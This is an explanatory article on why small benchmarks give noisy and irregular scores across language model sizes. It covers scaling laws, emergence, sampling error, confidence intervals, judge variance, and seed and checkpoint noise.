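# Why small benchmarks give noisy and irregular results across language model sizes

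## Background: benchmarks, test loss and model size

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers often train these models in families, using the same recipe at several sizes or on several amounts of data. Within a family, larger models predict unfamiliar text better than smaller ones, and the improvement is regular enough to fit with a short formula. Scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers) are much less regular. On a small benchmark, a larger model may score the same as a smaller one, lower, or far higher than the smaller models' scores would suggest. Some of this irregularity comes from the measurement and some from the models.

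### From tokens to test loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its computation, so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a large amount of text.

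Test loss measures how well this worked on text that the model did not see in training. For a test text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(token t | the tokens before t)

where the sum runs over all T tokens. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. At probability 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. Lower is better, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 3 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 5%. Zero is out of reach, since nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty.

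### How a benchmark produces a score

Computing a benchmark score takes more steps. The evaluator puts each question into a prompt, which may also contain an instruction and a few solved examples (a "few-shot" prompt). For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator usually computes the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. For open questions, such as the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, the model writes out a solution and a program checks the final answer. A metric turns each answer into a number, most often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the score is the average over all questions.

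A benchmark score means little without the chance level, the score expected from random guessing. MMLU, an exam-like benchmark with 57 subjects, offers four options per question, so its chance level is 25%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher 60.0% and their own Chinchilla 67.6%. On an open-answer test, the chance level is close to zero.

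### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss or score from the size of a model, its data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training, in FLOP). Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the test loss follows a power law in size and another in data:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076 and N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10^13

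L(D) = (D_c / D)^α_D, with α_D ≈ 0.095 and D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10^13

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and token positions, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The exponents α_N and α_D determine how fast the loss falls. The constants N_c and D_c depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. The formula in N applies when data is plentiful, and the formula in D applies when the model is large enough that data limits the loss. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. This reduction is modest, but the trend held across six orders of magnitude in N.

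Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and put size and data into one expression:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The practical conclusion was that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, tested this conclusion. It used the same training compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and scored higher on most benchmarks.

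The published constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) were faulty because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure and refitted the formula. They kept the same form but got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With the new constants, the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla's, whereas the old ones implied about 70. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.53 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, and 1.97 for one of Chinchilla's size and data, so all the visible progress between those two models happens within about half a nat of loss.

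Developers still plan large training runs by extrapolating from small ones in this way, but they no longer aim for 20 tokens per parameter in every model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers deliberately train small models far beyond it because small models cost less to run. Two models with equal parameter counts may therefore have seen very different amounts of data. When benchmark scores for unrelated models are plotted against parameter count, the line may be ragged only because parameter count is a poor choice of horizontal axis.

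### Why the loss curve is smooth

Test loss over a broad corpus is continuous and averages over a very large number of tokens and many skills. A test of 300 questions scored right or wrong has none of these properties. That size is realistic, since *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) set 300 as the minimum for entries to a contest on scaling trends and recommended around 1,000.

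Take continuity. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.15. The loss on that answer falls from 2.30 to 1.90. If a wrong option still holds a probability of 0.60, the right-or-wrong score is zero for both models, and the gain leaves no trace. Later the correct option may overtake its rival by a hair, and the score for that question goes from 0 to 1 in a single step. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, saw the hidden part of this on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks. Among small models the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed near chance. (Schaeffer and colleagues built a general critique on this in 2023, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) sums up as the claim that most apparent jumps vanish under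 continuous metrics.)

Test loss is also less noisy because it is averaged over far more items. Kaplan and colleagues held back 660 million tokens as their test set. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so at that size the oddities of single tokens cancel almost completely. Neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent, so the effective number is smaller, but even a thousandth of 660 million is more than two thousand times 300. On the 300-question test, one lucky guess moves the score by a third of a percentage point, and there may be many lucky guesses. The loss still varies somewhat between runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), by about 0.02 according to Kaplan and colleagues' estimate. At a loss of 3, however, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.15, which is much larger than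 that variation. On a single benchmark, the gain from a larger model often does not exceed the random variation so clearly. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which compares models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, reports accuracies that vary considerably from one saved copy of a model to the next, most of all for small models.

Test loss averages over many skills, so it can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that a model acquires knowledge in indivisible pieces, the most frequently useful first. Suppose the k-th piece is useful on a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), and every piece reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies. After the model has learned n pieces, the remaining loss above the minimum is the sum over all the missing pieces,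 which is proportional to n^−α, a smooth power law.

To check that this can happen in practice, they trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles, some of which appeared more often than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of bits was odd or even. The loss on any single puzzle stayed flat and then dropped abruptly at some scale of network or data, while the mean loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

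Real text fits the simple picture less neatly. Michaud and colleagues followed about 10 million tokens across the Pythia family of models and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but most improved at several. They suggest that these tokens draw on several pieces of knowledge at once, which is plausible but assumes the hypothesis is true. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found a pattern closer to the simple picture. In over 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, the loss on a typical token stayed level, fell within a short stretch and levelled off again. When they repeated runs with new seeds, the fall came at about the same point. They could closely reconstruct the slope of the average loss from the distribution of these points, using one average shape for the fall on every token. However,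 their method fits one S-shaped step to each token, so it will pick out one main event even where there may have been several. How abruptly a model learns a single token therefore seems less settled than the point both groups agree on, which is that the average hides improvements that come at different times. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, reach a similar view by sorting examples into groups whose loss changes together during training.

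A 300-question addition test measures one skill or a few related ones, so there are few other skills to average out a sudden improvement. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes individual tasks on which performance rises steadily with scale, flattens out or gets worse, while overall loss falls smoothly. Covering many subjects does not always prevent sudden jumps. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but Wei and colleagues found that the models they compared scored at chance on average up to about 10 billion parameters and well above chance from 70 billion. The questions may share some requirement unrelated to their subjects.

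### Emergence, inverse scaling and U-shaped scaling

MMLU's curve is an example of emergence. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and the trend in the smaller models could not have predicted it. On a plot, the score stays near chance up to some size and then rises sharply. In their arithmetic example, which includes three-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models score close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jump at 2 × 10^22 FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 10^23 FLOP (68 billion parameters), so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. The recent Delphi models show the same pattern. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that their GSM8K scores stayed near the floor until 10^22 FLOP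 and that accuracy was 25.9% at 10^23 FLOP.

In inverse scaling, the score gets worse as models get larger and their training loss improves. One winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest run by McKenzie and colleagues, asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including typos such as "prios" for "priors". Small models usually copy the typo, while larger ones more often correct it, which is the wrong answer.

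In U-shaped scaling, the score falls with model size and then rises again at larger sizes. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Six of the eleven curves turned upwards at the end, including the one for the copying task, although the largest model did only about as well as the smallest on that task. Each curve has only four points because there were only four PaLM sizes. Even so, a falling curve may be the left half of a U, and results from smaller models alone cannot show whether it is.

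### What depends on the curves

Training a large model on every candidate set of training data would cost too much, so developers test the candidates on small models. In a common procedure, which *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) surveys, they train small models on different mixtures of sources, fit a formula to the results and use it to search for the best mixture. *DataDecide* (2025) tested such choices with 25 collections of text and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. How well the small models' results identified the best data depended on the benchmark. MMLU took little compute to predict, while SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, remained difficult to predict at every size. When the small models' scores are mostly noise, the developer is in effect choosing the data for an expensive training run at random.

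Safety teams want to use the curves to predict, as van Adrichem and colleagues put it, at what scale larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities, before anyone trains those models. If small models score at the benchmark's floor, there is no trend to extrapolate. On the Delphi family, a standard scaling law fitted to models of up to 10^22 FLOP predicted about half the true GSM8K accuracy of the 10^23 FLOP model, 12 percentage points too low. If the benchmark had measured a hazardous capability, the forecast would have understated the danger. An accidental jump in scores among small models could just as easily cause a false alarm.

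When a benchmark curve jumps, dips or fluctuates while the loss falls smoothly, the five possible causes to check are too few questions, variation between training runs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the prompt and answer format, the choice of metric, and tasks whose design makes them narrow or misleading.

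## Error from the small number of questions

A benchmark's questions are a sample. The makers of a 100-question algebra test could have written 100 other algebra questions, and the same model would have scored somewhat differently on those. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as random draws from an unlimited supply of similar ones. An evaluator usually wants to know the model's true accuracy, meaning its average score over the whole supply. The difference between the measured score and the true accuracy is the sampling error. On a small benchmark, this error alone is often large enough to distort the curve of score against model size.

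### The standard error of a score

Call the true accuracy p. On one randomly drawn question the model scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean score is p. Because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent questions add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance n·p(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get an accuracy divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical size of the random error:

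SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators do not know p, so they use the measured score instead. With enough questions, about 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. The table gives all values in percentage points.

| Questions | Value of one question | SE at 50% accuracy | Range of 95% of scores at 50% accuracy | SE at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 32 to 68 | 5.5 |
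| 100 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 40 to 60 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 2.9 | 44 to 56 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 47 to 53 | 0.9 |

A test's resolution, the smallest score difference it can register, is the value of one question, but its standard error is much larger. On a 300-question test, one question is worth a third of a percentage point, while the standard error at 50% accuracy is almost nine times as large. Halving that error requires four times as many questions.

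Miller's general formula, SE = √(Var(s)/n), also applies to test loss, because it holds for any score s with finite variance, including the loss on a single token. Suppose the losses on individual tokens have a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3 nats, a reasonable assumption given that loss is close to zero on easy tokens and can reach 8 or 10 on surprising ones. The standard error over a million independent tokens is then 3/1,000, or 0.003 nats. If dependence between neighbouring tokens makes the million equivalent to only 10,000 independent ones, the standard error rises to 0.03 nats.

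The gain of about 0.15 nats from doubling the parameters is 50 standard errors in the first case and still 5 in the second. On a 100-question test, a 5-point gain in accuracy is one standard error.

### Models in the wrong order

Take a small model with a true accuracy of 50% and a larger one with 55%, and give each its own set of n questions. The variances of the two scores add up, so the standard error of the difference is

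√((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n) = √(0.4975/n)

With 100 questions per model, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 7.1 points, so the true difference of 5 points is 0.71 standard errors. The larger model scores lower than the smaller one about 24% of the time, if half of the ties are counted as cases where it scores lower. This falls to 11% with 300 questions per model and 1% with 1,000.

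Comparing more models in a family gives more chances for a false dip, where a better model scores lower than a worse one. Suppose five models have true accuracies of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60%, and each is tested on its own 100 questions. Each of the four steps from one model to the next has about a 24% chance of pointing downwards, so the plot will show almost one false dip on average, caused by the sampling of questions rather than by the models.

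Developers usually give every model the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another, so comparing two models question by question (a paired comparison) cancels part of the error in the difference between their scores. It does not reduce the error in each model's own score.

### Weak abilities that look absent

When a model's accuracy is near zero, the standard error is small, but a short test may not distinguish weak ability from none. A model with a true accuracy of 2% has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of failing all the questions on a 50-question test and scoring exactly zero. The chance falls to 13% with 100 questions and 0.2% with 300.

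A small number of questions can produce a curve that looks like emergence. Suppose that true accuracy doubles with each model size, from 0.5% to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16%, and that each model answers a different set of 50 questions. The three smallest models score zero with probabilities of about 78, 60 and 36%, so all three score zero in about one model family in six. The plot then shows a flat line followed by a rise, although true accuracy doubled at every step. If the smallest model does answer one question correctly, it scores 2%, which is four times its true accuracy.

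Multiple-choice tests can similarly fail to detect accuracy slightly above chance. With four options, guessing gives an average accuracy of 25%, and a model that has learned a little may have a true accuracy of 28%. On 100 questions, that model will score 25% or less about 29% of the time, and an evaluator would think it was guessing.

### Questions that come in groups

The formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. MGSM contains the same 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. DROP and RACE-H, two reading tests, ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so the second and third questions add less information than the first.

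Miller corrects for this with the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j from the same group. A pair increases the error if both scores are on the same side of the average, and reduces it if they are on opposite sides. The pairs roughly cancel when scores within a group are unrelated, leaving the ordinary standard error, but if the scores in a group always agree, the whole group counts as one question.

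For example, suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, five on each of 20 passages, and a model gets all five right on half of the passages and all five wrong on the others. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Each passage has 20 ordered pairs of questions, for a total of 400. Each pair contributes 0.25, so the extra term is 400 × 0.25/100², or 0.01. The clustered standard error is √(0.0025 + 0.01), or 11.2 points, the same as for 20 independent questions.

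Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM and only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 700. The effect of clustering evidently varies a great deal between benchmarks, so the evaluator has to compute it from the scores.

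Lengthening a test by rewording its questions also creates groups of related questions. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan (2026) writes six paraphrases of each of 30 questions and treats the 180 versions as 30 independent units.

Carefully selected questions can give a more accurate estimate than a random sample of the same size. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on the whole of MMLU from 100 curated questions, less than 1% of the benchmark, with an average error under 2%. With 100 random questions, the average error would be about 4 points for a model that scores 50%. One way to select the questions is to find those where a right or wrong answer predicts the result on many others. These patterns come from models already tested, and *tinyBenchmarks* warns that they can fail for a model specialised in one domain. They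 could presumably also fail for a much larger model. The method also estimates only the score on MMLU's existing questions, not how well those questions represent their subjects.

### Intervals for small samples

Evaluators often report a 95% confidence interval, computed as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the method works, these intervals contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws has an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution.

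The approximation fails when there are few questions and the score is close to 0 or 100%. Scores can't go past the ends of the scale, so their distribution near either end is lopsided. The evaluator also computes the standard error from the measured score, so a score of zero gives a standard error of zero. The interval for a model that failed all 50 questions then runs from 0 to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model could never succeed. With one to three correct answers out of 50, the lower end of the interval falls below 0%.

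Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 tests for each at lengths of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often on shorter tests. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the model's own results, also gave intervals that were too narrow. It cannot estimate the error when a model scores zero, because every resample also contains only failures.

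They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval tries out each possible true accuracy p, computes the standard error from that p instead of from the measured score, and keeps p if the measured score lies within 1.96 of these standard errors. With z = 1.96 and a measured score ŝ, the ends of the interval are

(ŝ + z²/2n ± (z/2n) · √(4n·ŝ(1 − ŝ) + z²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, the probabilities of the possible accuracies follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k, and the interval covers its middle 95%. The three methods give these results for a 50-question test.

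| Correct out of 50 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 7.1% | 0.05 to 7.0% |
| 1 | −1.9 to 5.9% | 0.4 to 10.5% | 0.5 to 10.4% |
| 25 | 36.1 to 63.9% | 36.6 to 63.4% | 36.6 to 63.4% |

Miller recommends the normal interval for tests with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance how many are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on long tests. The choice of interval hardly matters for a model near 50%, even with 50 questions. It matters for scores near 0% or 100%, and the smallest models in a family often score near 0%. A model that gets none of 50 questions right could still have a true accuracy of 7%.

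The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, its coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal interval. In their simulations of grouped questions with little data, only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each group gave correct intervals, while the ordinary standard error and Miller's clustered version did not. The clustered formula is therefore not enough for a short test made of a few long passages.

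### What the usual standard error leaves out

So far, the only source of error has been which questions the test contains. Many newer benchmarks use a second language model, the judge, to grade the answers, and another judge might grade them differently. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had several judges grade the same material under several wordings of the instructions, and split the variation in the results by source. In two applications, to safety ratings and to labels of political ideology, the usual standard error was 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected one. The real uncertainty was therefore two to three times what an evaluator would have reported. (Jerry Kaplan cites this result as 40 to 60%, a lower range than the one in Messing's current text.)

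The usual standard error omits variation from the choice of judge, the wording of the prompt, and interactions between these and the individual answers. For 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Disagreements between judges over particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the prompt's wording affected each judge's ratings added 12.4%. Variation between the answers themselves, the part that more questions would reduce, accounted for 20.8%.

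Adding questions narrows the reported interval around one judge's average but does not correct for a lenient judge, so the interval may be centered on the wrong value. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% intervals contained the target value reasonably often at 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time at 2,000.

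On MMLU, by contrast, which has an answer key and needs no judge, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance to the questions and 2.7% to the wording of the prompt. Accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. The analysis excluded a fifth wording, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Without that instruction, many responses broke off before giving an answer. Including this wording and counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. The simple formula is therefore a fair guide for a test with an answer key, as long as the answer format works.

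How much correction a score needs also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Messing's intervals account for untried judges and wordings, so they are too wide for someone who cares only about a fixed panel. If one judge grades a whole model family, its general leniency shifts every point on the curve by a similar amount and barely changes the curve's shape. A judge that favours the style of certain models would distort the shape, and Messing's method does not yet isolate that effect.

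Some published intervals leave out the error from the choice of questions. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from differences in difficulty between questions and one from a model's varying answers to the same question. Rerunning a test shows only the second part. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents working in a command line, bases its intervals on such reruns. Those intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The ranking of neighbouring models is therefore weakly supported, although overlap does not prove that two models are equally good.

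### Small samples in current benchmarks

Questions near the limit of what models can do are expensive to write, so the hardest tests tend to be short. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 edition of a set of research-level mathematics problems, has 43 problems. Reported scores normally exclude the two that are published, so each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 points. A model that solves 40 of the 41 scores 97.6%, with a Wilson interval from 87% to 99.6%.

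Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the previous edition's 48 unpublished problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six. The Wilson interval for six out of 48 is 6 to 25%, so the matching scores are weaker evidence of a reliable result than they seem. Mistakes in the questions also affect the score more on a short test, and standard errors don't account for wrong answer keys. For the 2026 edition, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. Each of these 19 problems had been worth about two percentage points.

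A benchmark can also have many questions but few that give much information about a particular model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tests models on software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve of success rate against task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. For a strong model, a two-minute task gives little information about the time horizon, so the estimate depends mainly on the few longest tasks.

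METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now carries a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

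A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In a March technical note, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes with all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the roughly 15% that are public. The drop came almost entirely from a group of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR sees the drop as an example of the noise that comes from using few tasks.

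When long tasks are scarce, the estimate also depends more on the assumed shape of the curve, which sometimes gives odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its results. Removing a few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve steeper. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar result for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its failures on all the tasks lasting two to four hours pulled the curve down.

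Adding tasks of the right length reduces the error. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number lasting at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

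## Variation between training runs, checkpoints and sampled answers

Even with the same recipe and benchmark, a model's score usually changes if a developer trains it again with another seed, stops training a few thousand steps earlier, or has it answer the questions a second time. On a curve of score against model size, these changes look like effects of size. A longer test averages out luck in individual answers, but it doesn't remove differences between training runs. If one run happens to produce a model that is worse at arithmetic, that model will be worse on a thousand arithmetic questions too.

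### Random sampling of answers

Because a model picks its tokens at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures how much this adds to the variance of a score, using Miller's split between questions and answers. Let p_i be the model's chance of answering question i correctly, and p̄ the average of these chances over N questions. Then

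total variance = variance from questions + variance from answers

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − p̄)² + (1/N) · Σ p_i(1 − p_i)

The first sum is zero if all questions are equally hard for the model, and the second is zero if the model always gets the same result on the same question. Each part has its own standard error, which shrinks as the test gets longer. The usual standard error of a score is computed from the variance on the left-hand side, so it already includes the randomness from sampling answers when the model answers each question once.

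A model might have a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 50 easy questions on a test and a 10% chance for each of 50 hard ones. The variance from differences in difficulty between questions is then 0.16, and the variance from randomness in the sampled answers is 0.09. For the score on the whole test, the standard error is 4 percentage points from questions, 3 from answers and 5 in total. If the model answers every question ten times and the evaluator averages the results, the standard error from answers falls to 0.9 points, but the total only falls to 4.1.

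Sampling several answers per question helps much more when comparing two models on the same test. Suppose a smaller model has a 90% chance of answering some questions correctly and a 10% chance on the rest, while a larger model has chances of 95% and 15%. Because the gain is 5 points on every question, the choice of questions adds no error to the measured difference. If each model answers each question once, sampling gives that difference a standard error of 4.2 points, so the true gain is barely larger than one standard error. With ten answers per question, the standard error falls to 1.3 points and the gain is almost four standard errors.

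Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on shared questions and found that random variation in the models' answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of the standard error from answers. It was about a sixth in a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, tested on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In that comparison, averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to roughly a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

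On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the scores of two models near 50% have to differ by about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level if the evaluator ignores that both models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points. Averaging many answers to each question, without that comparison, also lowers it to 8. Wang estimates that 2 to 4 points are enough when both methods are used.

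The balance between the two kinds of noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, questions contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.2 and answers more at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature makes a score more repeatable, but not a better estimate of how the model would do on new questions.

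Computing the variance on each question and then averaging measures the noise from sampled answers better than rerunning the whole test a few times and taking the standard deviation of the scores. In Wang's example, with 100 questions and five answers to each, the variance of the per-question estimate is about 500 times smaller. The measurements cover only tests with right and wrong answers, and they don't include the extra error from questions that come in groups.

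Repeated runs matter most when a test consists of one long task. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran two checkpoints of one model ten times each on a network attack. One checkpoint completed the attack in three runs and the other in six. If the checkpoints were equally capable, chance would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the evaluator would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

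### Differences between seeds and checkpoints

The randomness in sampled answers averages out over many questions because the model makes a new random draw for each one. Wang points out that a training seed affects all the answers together. If one seed produces a model with a true accuracy of 40% and another produces one with 60%, a million-question benchmark will measure both accuracies very precisely, but the gap between them will remain.

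The amount of variation between seeds depends on the benchmark. When Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed, significant differences appeared more often than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a question-answering test. They appeared less often on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. The seeds apparently differ on HellaSwag in little more than scattered individual answers, and a longer test averages out this kind of variation.

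Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues studied training noise on a larger scale in *Signal and Noise* (2025), using 30 benchmarks and 465 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The abstract gives the number of models as 375, and the 465 include 120 checkpoints from just four training runs. To separate the sources of noise, they trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each. Ten differed only in their random starting weights and ten only in the order of the training data.

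Accuracy also varies between checkpoints of a single run. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one 1-billion-parameter run, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points. The questions were the same each time, so the choice of questions did not cause this variation. A developer who reports the final checkpoint's accuracy has picked an arbitrary point within that range, and two neighbouring models in a family could easily swap ranks if both runs had stopped a little earlier.

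Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between late checkpoints also tended to have scores that varied a lot between seeds. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise accounted for 82% of the variation in noise from starting weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order. This is convenient because measuring checkpoint noise doesn't require training the model again, as measuring seed noise does. However, the two kinds of noise may differ in size.

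A standard deviation computed from a few checkpoints is a rough estimate. On most benchmarks, the value from five checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model came within 20% of the value from all 30 less than half of the time. With 20 checkpoints it usually did, but this somewhat overstates the accuracy of using 20, because they make up two-thirds of the full set.

Adding questions helped up to about 1,000, after which some benchmarks gained little. AutoBencher, which has over 30,000 questions written by a language model, had more checkpoint noise than a random sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, the simpler version of ARC Challenge. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, had little sampling error but a lot of checkpoint noise. A developer who relied on its standard error would be too confident in a curve drawn through single checkpoints.

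### The signal-to-noise ratio

Whether noise of one or two points matters depends on how far apart the models are. Heineman and colleagues therefore divide the spread of scores between models by the variation within one model's training run:

noise = √( Σ (m_i − m̄)² / (n − 1) ) / m̄

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

In the formula for noise, m_i is the score of the i-th of the last n checkpoints, and m̄ is the mean of those scores. The signal is calculated from the scores of the final checkpoints of different models trained with similar amounts of compute. Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks with different scales comparable.

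In one comparison, models were about equally far apart on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, with signals of 0.054 and 0.056. The noise was 0.004 on MMLU and 0.01 on CommonsenseQA, so the signal-to-noise ratios were roughly 13 and 6. A developer could therefore trust the models' order more on MMLU.

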